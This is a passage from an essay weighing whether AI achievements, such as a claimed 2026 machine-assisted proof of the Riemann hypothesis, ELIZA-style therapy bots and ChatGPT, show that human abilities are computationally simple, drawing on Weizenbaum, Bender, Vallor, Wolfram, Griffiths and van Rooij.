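for some constant $c > 0$. A fixed power $n^k$ is $e^{k \log n}$, and $(\log n)^{4/3}$ eventually outgrows any multiple of $\log n$, so no fixed power is enough. OpenAI's proof has 5/4 in place of 4/3. The result is also a warning against judging how hard a task is by how it looks, since the permanent has the tidier formula.

### Was it only search?

Buckmaster called the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, the neuroscientist Tony Zador develops the comparison for the Riemann hypothesis by treating proving a theorem as a search. The axioms already imply the theorem, and the difficulty is finding a chain of steps that leads to it among an enormous number of possible arguments. On this account, Claude searched more widely than any person could, just as Deep Blue searched more deeply.

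A well-known puzzle shows what would be missing if that were all. The puzzle is whether 31 dominoes, each covering two neighbouring squares, can cover the 62 squares left when two opposite corners are removed from a chessboard. A computer could try every arrangement and report that none works. A person can avoid the search by noticing that each domino covers one light and one dark square. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Both methods settle the question for this board, but the idea about colours also explains why the covering is impossible and settles the question for boards with 10 or 1,000 squares on a side. If people need ideas of this kind and a machine can do without them, the task is like the tunnel.

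But Deep Blue's sort of search could not have found the Riemann proof. If each of the proof's 17 million lines had involved a choice between two options, there would have been about $10^{5{,}000{,}000}$ candidates. Something had to pick out the promising steps, and Zador makes this point when he writes that only an AI trained on the literature of every field could search all the fields at once. Knowing what to try is a large part of what people mean by mathematical judgement. The analogy is therefore circular, because it assumes that Claude chose steps without judgement. The designers' description of Deep Blue's method supports that assumption for Deep Blue, but nobody has a comparable description of how Claude chose.

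In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) quotes a more specific prediction that Terence Tao made in March, that a proof would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Zador reports that, as far as anyone can yet tell, the proof needed no new type of mathematics. It may still contain a new connection. Zador used Claude to map five proofs written in Lean across 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof covered the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29% of the links between its steps joined different fields, also the highest share. He warns that he is not a mathematician and that software produced the map automatically. The map also does not show whether any of the connections is new. If mathematicians find an important new one, Tao was right about what the task required,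 and the machine helped to supply it. The task was simpler than he thought if they find only a combination of known methods.

It may take years to find out whether proving the Riemann hypothesis needed only search. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks the results announced on 20 November by how far people have "digested" them, and puts the Riemann proof last. Anyone who already says that search was enough is changing the criterion before having a reason to.

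Selection also matters, because mathematics has thousands of open questions, and a machine that attempts them all will first solve those that happen to suit it. The unit distance conjecture might have been one of these. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that the Riemann hypothesis is different because it was the problem people most often named in advance as a warning sign. That makes it hard to argue that the problem was solved only because it was unusually well suited to machines, but it doesn't show that solving it required the capacity people had in mind when they named it.

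The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus doubts that the machine did the task by itself. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) stresses that Alpöge, an exceptionally able mathematician, guided Claude for months. If Alpöge supplied the judgement, the proof shows only that a person and a machine can do the task together. That is a fair point about this proof, but it does not apply to all the others. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarises a *Quanta Magazine* report that contrasts Alpöge's long collaboration with hundreds of results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

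### Proof and understanding

Many mathematicians respond that producing proofs was never their goal. The topologist William Thurston gave the classic statement of this view in *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), where he said the real question was how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He had noticed that people unhappy with the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem mostly did not doubt that it was correct, but wanted to understand it.

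Thurston wrote this 32 years before the Riemann proof, so people who repeat it now did not invent the criterion to discount a machine's success. The criterion also applies to people. Thurston said that in his early work on foliations, a part of topology, he had proved theorems faster than he explained his ideas, and that other mathematicians had left the field.

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede build on Thurston. Their *After Math* (2026) distinguishes a logical notion of proof, which a machine can check, from an intelligible one, which gives people ideas they can grasp, share and use. The two used to go together, because nobody could produce an enormously complicated proof without understanding its main ideas. Now a proof can be logically correct without being intelligible. They conclude that OpenAI gave an answer to the Navier–Stokes problem in September but did not really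 solve it. Their *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* says much the same about the Riemann hypothesis.

The demand for understanding passes the test for an honest criterion, but the claim about solving is weaker. The question is whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, and people now know that it is. Mathematicians have long treated the classification of finite simple groups as solved, though few people have ever understood the whole human proof, which is spread over thousands of pages. De Toffoli and Duede could reply that the experts on each part understood it and could explain it to one another. That is a real difference from 17 million lines of Lean, but it concerns what came with the solution rather than whether the problem was solved.

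Their complaint also fits some of the year's results better than others. On the day of the Riemann proof, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu released a result about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction. Tao describes the proof as human-readable, though written with heavy AI assistance.

In *Understanding Proofs* (2008), the philosopher and logician Jeremy Avigad explains mathematical understanding in terms of abilities. Someone who understands a proof can fill in missing details, answer a sceptic, give an outline, identify the key idea and use it elsewhere. On this account, understanding a proof takes more than producing one, but a machine could show it by succeeding at these further tasks.

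Thurston's view that the purpose of mathematics is human understanding is reasonable, but it does not show whether people have a capacity that machines lack. A machine cannot supply human understanding just by understanding something itself, and that would remain true even if it understood every theorem better than we do.

### Letting go of "conventional assumptions"

Tao, by contrast, says that we have to let go of "conventional assumptions of what intellect is" (quoted by the computer scientist Boaz Barak in *Math after AI*, 2026). At the other extreme, Barak quotes the mathematician Weinreich, who calls for "total opposition to artificial mathematics", including a preference for hiring mathematicians who avoid AI.

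Tao's remark is compatible with two opposite conclusions. Solving hard problems may require less intellect than we assumed, as with chess, or it may require just as much, but intellect can take forms very unlike ours. Tao and Thurston agree that skill at producing proofs should not be the measure of a mathematician. But Thurston's criterion is about what people gain from mathematics, and Tao's remark is about what it takes to do it, so someone could accept both.

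Barak offers some historical support for changing the measure. In the sixteenth century, Italian mathematicians won jobs by solving equations in public duels and kept their formulas secret. Euclid and al-Khwarizmi are famous less for new discoveries than for organising known results. Proving new theorems became the most prized activity only later, and machines did not cause these changes. Mathematicians may have good reasons to change what they admire again.

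The present change is still suspect, because it comes just as machines have become good at the prized activity. De Toffoli and Duede say that even an intelligible proof from an AI would not settle the matter, since mathematicians also develop concepts, ask new questions, unify distant areas, and educate and sustain a community. A machine might do some of these things. Barak expects AI to find abstractions that make its results understandable to people, and warns that anyone who believes AI inherently incapable of posing problems or building theories is "bound to be disappointed". Sustaining a community of mathematicians is a different sort of criterion, because it is a reason to keep doing mathematics that would remain even if a machine proved every theorem.

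## The objection that people are misdescribed when measured by tasks

Gunderson accepted that the steam drill and John Henry did the same job, but humanist critics of AI object to describing human abilities as tasks. They argue that such a description, with an input, an output and a standard of success, keeps only the part of the ability that is easy to specify. A machine may then meet the description perfectly, partly because the description left out whatever the machine might have lacked.

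Devereaux made this kind of complaint when he said that an essay conveys a person's thoughts and is more than text of the right form. Psychotherapy is a harder case because patients want relief from their symptoms, which researchers can measure, but many also want another person to understand them. People have argued about machine therapists since 1966.

### ELIZA and the therapist as information processor

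In *ELIZA*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1966), a computer scientist at MIT, described a program that could hold a typed conversation. The program looked for keywords in what the user typed and applied a template to the sentence. If someone typed "It seems that you hate me", the program split the sentence into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". It dropped the first part and inserted "hate" into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would have done the same with any words between "you" and "me", whatever they meant. If it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark or returned to something from earlier in the conversation.

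The best-known version imitated a therapist in the style of Carl Rogers, who encouraged clients to talk by reflecting their words back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can seem to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. Weizenbaum pointed out that the knowledge and insight the patient credits to the therapist are the patient's own contribution.

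Weizenbaum hoped that explaining ELIZA would make it seem less magical, and that readers would think they could have written it themselves. Knowing how it worked did not have this effect on everyone. The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?* recounts that his secretary, who had seen him build the program, asked him to leave the room for privacy soon after she started using it.

Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford, saw a practical use for such programs. In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) presented a conversational program meant for patients. They wrote that one could view a human therapist as "an information processor and decision maker with a set of decision rules". They admitted that giving a program all of a therapist's rules would take considerable work. But in a passage quoted by eMHIC, a digital mental health organisation, they expected a computer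 system to handle several hundred patients an hour. They added that it would not replace the human therapist.

### What the description leaves out

Weizenbaum answered in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) by asking what psychiatrists must think they are doing with a patient if they can see the essence of a human encounter in "the simplest mechanical parody of a single interviewing technique". He objected more to the description of the therapist than to the program. If a therapist is something that follows rules to turn patients' sentences into suitable replies, then ELIZA is already a therapist, though a bad one, and needs only better engineering to become a good one.

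In one of Weizenbaum's sample conversations, the user reports being depressed and ELIZA prints that it is sorry to hear it. A therapist who said this would be either sorry or insincere, but ELIZA was neither. Whether that matters depends on what the therapist's sympathy is for. If it only helps the therapist find helpful things to say, a program that produces the same sentences without sympathy lacks nothing important. But if the sympathy is part of what the patient came for, the patient doesn't get it from the program, however good its sentences are.

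Some human activities, such as apologising, do work in the second way. Suppose that a friend forgets your wedding, and you later receive a graceful letter of apology. You then learn that a stranger wrote and sent it without your friend's knowledge. However good the wording is, your friend has not apologised. The stranger might still win a competition for the best-written apology. John Henry's muscles are different because they were a means to a tunnel, which can be dug without them.

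This is the strongest form of the humanist position, and it does not depend on any limit to what machines can produce. But it applies to fewer abilities than humanists sometimes want. It applies to apologising, promising and perhaps comforting, which depend on who does them and in what spirit. It does not apply to chess or mathematical proof, because the quality of a move and the validity of a proof do not depend on who produced them. The objection therefore has to be argued separately for each ability, and it seems to apply only partly to therapy.

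### Weizenbaum's argument and its gaps

The computer scientist Bruce Buchanan found a more definite argument in the book. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, put it roughly like this:

1. It is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons.
2. Computers can never fully understand human problems, because language cannot express some parts of human experience.
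3. It is therefore wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of human problems and empathy with them.

The first premise is moral and the second is factual, so someone can accept either without the other. Buchanan thought the first was harder to apply than Weizenbaum supposed, because we sometimes want to be anonymous, for example when we vote. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, did allow for some distance, and agreed that surgeons could not cut into living flesh without it. But he wanted them to retain some sense of the patient as a whole person, and he thought many had lost it.

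As for the second premise, Weizenbaum set no limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that its intelligence would always be "alien to genuine human problems and concerns" (quoted in Today in Science History) because it would acquire its knowledge from a different sort of life. This may be true, but it isn't enough to establish the premise. In *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), Weizenbaum had himself argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people as well as machines, and that how much is enough depends on the purpose of the conversation, so a therapist doesn't fully understand a patient either. He would have to show that a computer cannot understand enough for therapy, and people who disagree about what therapy is for will disagree about how much that is.

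He also distinguished deciding from choosing. Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* explains that he saw deciding as a computation that someone could eventually program, and choosing as a product of judgement that can take account of things like emotions. If "choosing" means whatever calculation cannot do, then computers never choose by definition, but we would still need evidence that people do.

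John McCarthy, who also reviewed the book, could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" certain mental disorders, but harms the patient. He feared that patients treated by a machine would come to see themselves as mere objects, and he could not call that a cure in any full sense.

The comparison with lobotomy is fair in principle, since a patient's symptoms can improve while the patient becomes worse off. But doctors could describe what lobotomy patients lost, and families could see it. Weizenbaum predicted a loss in how patients would regard themselves. Researchers could test that prediction by asking patients, but he offered it only as a belief. Buchanan complained of a similar gap elsewhere in Weizenbaum's book, where he asks why his reason for stopping some kinds of research should need explaining.

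Colby used the same moral premise to support treatment by computer. In 1967 he argued that herding thousands of patients into mental hospitals was dehumanising, and that computers might offer a chance to treat them as human again. Someone who cares about whole persons therefore has to ask whether a patient would otherwise get an attentive therapist, a crowded ward or nothing.

### Two studies of machine support

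*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin et al., 2025) tested a chatbot called Therabot on 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Of these, 106 got access to Therabot for four weeks and 104 were put on a waiting list. Average depression scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and by 2.6 points on the waiting list. Users spent more than six hours with it on average and rated their working relationship with it about as highly as patients rate theirs with human therapists.

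McCarthy's side can claim that a program relieved symptoms, which is much of what patients and health services want from therapy. But the trial compared it with waiting for treatment, so the result doesn't show that the program equals a therapist. Some of the benefit may have come from having anything at all to turn to. Weizenbaum's old explanation, that users themselves supply the sense of being understood, may also account for the high ratings they gave the relationship. The improvement in depression scores also doesn't show whether Therabot's users came to see themselves as objects.

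A second set of experiments bears more directly on what a task description might leave out. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants received AI-generated replies about their emotional experiences, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written the replies. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive than those who were told they came from AI. The difference came mainly from replies that expressed shared feeling or care. When people wanted emotional engagement, they consistently chose a human.

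Humanists can claim that people value something about support that is not in the text. The pattern even fits the apology example, since the label mattered most for messages that expressed someone's feelings. A defender of the task view can answer that the label changed only what participants believed, and that a machine's words worked very well on people who thought a person had written them. That is true, but those participants had been misled, much as someone can be really comforted by a forged letter from a friend who never wrote.

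Neither study can establish whether a machine understands anyone. The first measures an effect on patients, and the second measures how people's opinions of a reply vary with their beliefs about its source. Some of the difference in the second could be prejudice against machines, which might fade as people get used to them. *The Limits of Computation*, an article on Weizenbaum's book, describes his view that a conversation between two people can change both of them, and that a pretence of sympathy makes it alienating. Neither study's design captures this. A trial that records only the patient's symptoms, for example, misses any change in the therapist.

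### Bender, Altman and the parrot

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, co-wrote the 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", a term for systems that string words together according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. In December 2022, a few days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman posted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

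Bender considers this kind of remark dehumanising. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a 2023 *New York* magazine profile, she said that some people want so badly to believe in intelligent machines that they lower their estimate of themselves to match what a model can do. Her article *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"* (2024) extends the charge to the comparison between minds and computers in general. She argues that the comparison singles out one kind of mental activity as "intelligence" and devalues the rest of human experience.

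The belief that people produce sentences in much the way that language models do could be harmful and still be true. If it were true, Bender's objection would be a reason to be careful with the fact. Taken seriously, Altman's post states conclusion 2, but it gives no evidence about people and so no reason to believe it. It also leaves open whether, if a person and a model turned out to be alike, we had thought too highly of the person or not highly enough of the model.

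Bender also makes a factual argument. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), she and the computational linguist Alexander Koller imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which messages tend to follow which, and begins to answer one islander in place of the other. It does well with small talk. Then a bear attacks the islander it is answering, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. Bender and Koller argued that the octopus would have nothing useful to say, because it has never connected the words with bears or sticks.

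Today's language models, including those trained only on text, can answer such questions sensibly. Bender could reply that these models were trained on far more text about bears than the octopus had seen. That seems right, but it implies that the octopus failed for lack of text, and that a system with enough text might not need experience of bears. She could also say that the reader supplies the meaning, as ELIZA's users did. This explains vague replies well, such as a request to hear more about boats, but it is much less convincing when a model gives a specific instruction that the reader did not know and that turns out to work. The models may still lack something, but the bear question no longer shows that they do.

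### Vallor's mirror

In *The AI Mirror* (2024), the philosopher Shannon Vallor compares AI systems to mirrors. A mirror shows a face without containing one, and in her view a language model reflects recorded human thought without doing any thinking. She worries less about what models lack than about the risk that we will measure ourselves by the reflection.

Vallor's comparison of AI to a mirror fits a model that repeats common opinions in fluent prose. It fits less well when a model disproves the unit distance conjecture, which had been open since 1946, because there was no existing disproof for the model to reflect. Vallor can say that the disproof recombines human mathematics, but she would then need to explain why recombining counts as thought only when people do it, since most human mathematics also recombines earlier work.

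Her argument about self-image holds even if the mirror is inexact. In a 2024 essay for *Noema*, *The Danger of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she criticises the definition of artificial general intelligence in OpenAI's charter, which refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Accepting this as an account of human intelligence builds the machines' success into the description, because it excludes in advance whatever the market does not pay for, such as a parent's patience with a child.

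OpenAI could reply that it needed a target and never meant to define humanity, just as a driving test doesn't assess a candidate's patience with children. A narrow measure does no harm as long as people remember that it is narrow, but Vallor fears they will forget. Her fear is an empirical prediction, much like Weizenbaum's about patients. It would gain support if people who use AI heavily came to value human abilities less when no one pays for them.

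The philosopher Sasha Mudd makes the related point in Prospect that we value AI for its outputs, and most people do not care how it produces them, but we value human learning for its own sake and for the character it builds. A student who struggles with a problem may gain patience and the ability to weigh evidence, even if the answer is in the back of the book. This is a good reason to keep teaching people things that machines can do, but it does not imply that the machine's answer is worse or that no machine could reach it the way the student did.

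### Intelligence as a collective achievement

Most comparisons set a machine against one person. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026), in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*, call this a category error. A linguist and a biologist, they argue that human intelligence belongs mainly to groups, which share language, cooperate and build up knowledge over generations. Groups can outperform their most capable members. They write that AI systems do not cooperate or negotiate meaning, and "process information in isolation".

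The history of science supports the first part. Kepler could not have found his laws without Brahe's observations, and AI models that write proofs in Lean use a language and a library of mathematics that a large community built. When we measure performance by a task such as "prove this theorem", we credit whoever takes the last step and overlook all of that earlier work.

But language models also learned from the writing of millions of people, so dependence on others cannot be what sets us apart from them. The claim about isolation is also out of date, because developers now run groups of AI agents that divide up a job, exchange messages and check one another's work. If human groups are the right standard, the fair comparison is with groups of agents, and perhaps with mixed groups as well. Experiments can show which does better at a given task.

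We can also compare individuals. Everyone who sits an exam learned the subject from other people, but we can still ask which of them knows it. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger make a stronger argument when they specify what AI has missed. About 80% of online content is in ten languages, although people speak more than 7,000. We should therefore expect models to do worse with languages and ways of life that have left little text, and anyone who speaks one of those languages can test this.

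They also mention accountability, which is harder to test by performance. A scientist who publishes a false result can lose colleagues' trust, and a friend who breaks a promise owes an explanation. Several agents may exchange thousands of messages without owing each other anything. As with the apology, the missing element may be a relationship between people, which need not affect the quality of the work.

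### Worth and work

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) brings many of these objections together. It argues that AI researchers understand intelligence "functionally", as the ability to produce suitable responses, and gives the Turing test as an example. A person's intelligence, by contrast, involves the whole of life, including the body, relationships with others and an openness to truth and goodness. *Antiqua et Nova* warns that comparing human intelligence too closely with AI risks a view on which "people are valued based on the work they can perform". It holds that a person's worth does not depend on skills or success, so an unconscious person keeps that worth, as does an older person who is suffering and can no longer use their abilities.

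Pope Leo XIV returned to the subject in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. He said that human beings "always transcend the sum of their achievements" and any possible technical simulation, according to the US bishops' conference (USCCB) in *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

The claim about worth is moral, and no benchmark result could refute it. The note bases it on the belief that God created people in his image, but many people who do not share that belief also think that an unconscious patient matters as much as anyone else. The claim does not support the note's factual statements about machines, such as the statement that AI can perform tasks but lacks "the ability to think". If worth does not depend on ability, people would have the same worth even if machines could think.

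Those factual statements need evidence of their own. The Vatican's note says that AI has no body, a point Dreyfus also makes, and no personal history of illness or reconciliation to learn from. It adds that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment. If a lack of experience makes a system worse at moral judgement, its advice should be worse, and a machine that kept giving wise advice in unfamiliar situations would be evidence against the claim. The note describes empathy, by contrast, as a way one person relates to another, and denies that AI can have it, however well AI simulates empathetic responses. If that is what empathy is, good replies could not show that a machine has it, and for the same reason, a machine's lack of empathy does not imply that its replies will be bad.

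A Catholic could therefore accept that a program gives excellent advice, and even that Simon was right about how people solve puzzles, without rejecting anything the note teaches about human dignity. Simon's reductive claim about judgement and genius would be harder to accept, though because of the note's view of what a person is, not its teaching on dignity.

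## Does a working program show that an ability is computationally simple?

How much computation people's abilities take is a separate question from what gives people their worth. Wolfram thinks ChatGPT gives us part of the answer to the first question.

### What Wolfram infers from ChatGPT's essays

Wolfram notes in *What Is ChatGPT Doing … and Why Does It Work?* that for decades computers could run long computations that have no shortcut but could not write essays. ChatGPT can write essays, but computations of that kind are as hard as ever, so he concludes that essay writing is computationally simpler than we thought.

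From this he infers that language is "somehow simpler than it seems". He expects scientists to find "laws of language", fairly simple rules for meaningful sentences, much like the rules of grammar for well-formed ones. He thinks ChatGPT implicitly discovered these laws during training.

He is more careful about people. He says much of what happens when we produce language is probably similar. But he thinks the brain learns differently and in some ways much more efficiently, and that ChatGPT's lack of internal loops limits what it can compute.

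He also argues, more modestly, that language does not require anything beyond a network of neurons, such as undiscovered physics. A brain has about 100 billion neurons and perhaps 100 trillion connections. ChatGPT writes fluently with only about as many connections as a brain has neurons. This is a good argument, because if a system can do a task without some ingredient, the task does not require it. The claim that language has simple laws needs more support.

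### Simple in one way, costly in another

The measures of simplicity (program length, steps, memory and the cost of learning) often disagree.

How simple a Rubik's cube solution is depends on whether we measure moves or memory. Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, points out that any scrambled cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but that the shortest solutions have so little structure that a computer has to store them in a gigantic table. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet.

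The game of Nim shows that a method can be hard to learn even if the program for it is short. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The winning method is to write the heap sizes in binary and leave your opponent an even number of 1s in every column. Heaps of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, so only the middle column has an odd number of 1s. Taking two counters from the heap of 3 changes 011 to 001, which makes every column even. A program that plays this way needs only a few lines. But Søren Riis says in Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game playing still has flaws, research shows* that programs that learn by playing against themselves, in the style of DeepMind's AlphaZero, can become competitive at Nim while "missing optimal moves across many positions".

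Wolfram found something similar with brackets. A program can check that a row of brackets balances just by adding 1 for each opening bracket, subtracting 1 for each closing one, and making sure the count never falls below zero and ends at zero. He trained a small network of ChatGPT's type, with about 400,000 weights, on about 10 million examples. In one case the trained network still gave a 15% probability to a closing bracket that would have been a mistake, and it failed on long rows.

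The original ChatGPT scores very differently on the different measures. These are Wolfram's 2023 figures, where a token is a word or piece of a word:

| Measure | The original ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Successive layers for each token | About 400 |
| Calculations for each token | About 175 billion |
| Learned numbers (weights) in memory | 175 billion |
| Text used for training | A few hundred billion words |
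| Calculations for training | Roughly $3 \times 10^{22}$ |

The last figure comes from a rough rule. Training a network with $n$ weights takes about $n$ words of text, and each word involves every weight, so training takes about $n^2$ calculations. Writing a 1,500-word essay, which is about 2,000 tokens, takes $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ calculations. By this estimate, training ChatGPT took about as much computation as writing 90 million essays.

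Newer models take far more computation to train. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion weights and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens. Its training took about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ calculations, over a thousand times the estimate for ChatGPT.

Essay writing is therefore shallow for ChatGPT in the sense that each token needs only a short chain of steps. It isn't simple in memory or learning. (Simon, who counted the memory of his ant-like human as part of the environment, might have left the weights out of the bill.)

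The number of weights in ChatGPT also bears on Wolfram's laws of language. Wolfram observes that it is only slightly smaller than the number of words in the training text, so the network compresses the text very little. The network must have found some regularities, since 40,000 common words make over 60 trillion three-word sequences, far more than anyone has written down. But a program almost as long as its training text is weak evidence that the regularities are few and simple. Wolfram believes that a much shorter program exists. He may be right, but nobody has written one, and ChatGPT could perform just as well if none existed.

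### A program sets an upper limit

If a program does a task in a million steps, the task needs at most a million steps, which computer scientists call an upper bound. Someone may later find a quicker method, and slower ones may already be in use.

For example, the method of multiplication taught in schools multiplies every digit of one number by every digit of the other. For 23 × 41 that means four small multiplications. In 1960 the Russian mathematician Anatoly Karatsuba found a way to manage with three, which here are 2 × 4 = 8, 3 × 1 = 3 and (2 + 3) × (4 + 1) = 25. Subtracting 8 and 3 from 25 leaves 14, and

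$$8 \times 100 + 14 \times 10 + 3 = 943$$

For two numbers of 1,000 digits, applying Karatsuba's trick repeatedly cuts the number of small multiplications from a million to about 57,000. Karatsuba showed that multiplication was easier than mathematicians had thought, but children went on using four small multiplications to work out 23 × 41. Similarly, ChatGPT's method puts an upper limit on how much computation is needed to write an essay, but it doesn't show how much a human writer uses.

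To learn whether language is computationally shallow for people, we need evidence about people, and some of Wolfram's figures help. He says a neuron can fire up to about a thousand times a second. Someone talking at 150 words a minute has 0.4 seconds for each word, which is time for at most about 400 pulses one after another. Fluent speakers therefore cannot run through millions of successive steps between one word and the next. This gives Wolfram's idea of shallowness some support that does not depend on ChatGPT. It applies less well to essays, because a writer can spend a morning on one paragraph. It also limits only the number of successive steps, and a brain with 100 trillion connections can do a great deal of work at each step.

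An upper bound also holds only for the inputs and the standard that someone has tested. ChatGPT's early essays put an upper bound on the computation needed for a passable essay, but a good one may need more. We also can't extend Wolfram's argument to the mathematical proofs of 2026. He contrasted essays with mathematics, and said that a neural network would need outside tools for serious mathematical work. Today's models often write out long workings before they answer, and each token of the working is another pass through the network, so the computation behind a proof is not shallow, though the total may still be small.

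Testing one task at a time can also mislead. *What cognitive science can learn from AI* argues that the best solution to a single task may be quite different from one that handles many tasks fairly well. A person uses the same brain to write essays, recognise faces and cross roads. Even if we knew the least computation needed to write essays, we might know little about how much is needed by a system that must also do the other tasks.

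### What a child and a champion have to learn from

People learn from far less data than machines do. GPT-3, the language model behind the original ChatGPT, was trained on over 400 billion tokens. Griffiths calculates that a person speaking 150 words a minute without a break would need more than 5,000 years to say that much. At that rate, Llama's 15 trillion tokens would take about 190,000 years.

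A child who heard non-stop speech for ten hours a day would hear about 330 million words in ten years, and few children hear that much. Even so, if we count a token as a word, GPT-3 received about 1,200 times as much language as this child, and Llama about 45,000 times as much.

Games show a similar gap. A Go professional who played five games a day for 40 years would play 73,000. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol.

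These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the machines. A ten-year-old speaks one or two languages, while a language model also learns law, chemistry and programming from its text. Children can see and touch the things people talk about, and can ask questions when they are confused. Still, the gap is so large that people and language models probably learn language differently.

Griffiths traces the difference to three human limits:

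- **Time:** Nobody has as much as a million hours in which to learn, and someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not live to see them all.
- **Computation:** Each person has one brain of fixed size, so we break problems into parts and set ourselves subgoals. A machine with enough computing power can plan all the way to the end. This may be why Go experts find some machine moves alien.
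- **Communication:** We cannot copy what we know into another brain, so we need language, teaching and institutions that outlast us. Engineers can copy a trained network in full.

On this account, much of what we call human intelligence is a way of coping with scarce resources. *Less is More* (2025) makes a related case about the brain, arguing that its limited energy supply restricts working memory and favours efficient coding of information. A machine without these limits can succeed by other means, so its success is weak evidence of how hard the problem is for a creative animal with one brain and one lifetime.

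A learner with few examples needs an inductive bias, which is anything besides the data that steers it towards some conclusions over others. People learn from few examples, so their biases must be strong and well suited to what they learn. If simplicity is measured by the amount of data needed for learning, a child is much simpler than GPT-3, but the child may start with more built in.

### Evolution's share of the bill

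Griffiths suggests that those biases came from evolution, which did something like the "pre-training" of a language model, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. A newborn gazelle can soon run because most of the learning already happened through natural selection among its ancestors. If we count hundreds of millions of years of evolution as part of a child's learning, people may no longer seem to be such efficient learners.

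This reply is right about the total amount of computation, but evolution could pass on only a limited amount of information. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, each of them one of four, so it can hold at most 6 billion binary digits. ChatGPT's weights would take up 1.4 trillion binary digits even at eight per weight, over 200 times as many. The genome can't store a separate setting for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections, let alone English vocabulary. We must inherit something closer to a plan for a brain that learns well. That plan is short compared with a language model, although finding it took an enormous amount of computation.

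The reply also applies to machines. Language models learn from text written by people whose brains evolved, so anyone who counts evolution as part of the child's training should count it as part of the model's too. The remaining difference is in what each learner needs during its own training, and the child needs far less.

### A proof that machines cannot learn to be like us?

Finding one method that works gives an upper bound on the computation a problem needs. A lower bound requires a proof that every possible method needs at least a certain amount, which no machine's success can provide. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) claims to have such a proof and concludes that creating human-like minds by learning from data is intractable. A problem is intractable if the number of steps needed to solve it grows faster than any fixed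 power of its size. At size 100, for example, $n^2$ is 10,000 steps, while $2^n$ is about $10^{30}$.

They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who collects examples of situations and of what people did in them. Ingenia wants a program that behaves like a person in new situations. To make the result stronger, van Rooij and colleagues make the job easier than it is in real life:

- The data contain no errors, and Ingenia can sample them freely.
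- Ingenia may use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet.
- A suitable program definitely exists, and it may be quick to run.
- Ingenia needs only some reasonable chance of finding a program that does slightly better than guessing.

In symbols, a program $A$ is good enough if, for a situation $s$ drawn at random,

$$\Pr[A(s) \in B_s] \ge \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, $B_s$ contains those a person might show in situation $s$, and $n$ is the length of the situation's description. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be tiny, as long as it shrinks no faster than one over some fixed power of $n$. Suppose 10 of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, so guessing succeeds 1% of the time. With $n = 100$ and a margin of $1/n^2$, a program that succeeds 1.01% of the time is good enough.

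The proof relies on a puzzle that the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved intractable in 2022, given standard assumptions. You see strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1, and must decide which of two things is true. Either a short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than chance. Suppose that Ingenia has a fast learning method. You could give it the strings as "situations" and the labels as "behaviours", then test the resulting program on new strings. If the program did better than chance, you would know that a perfect program exists. This would quickly solve Hirahara's puzzle, so Ingenia cannot have such a method.

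Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy" that is wrong in exponentially many situations, however impressive it looks.

### Where the proof falls short

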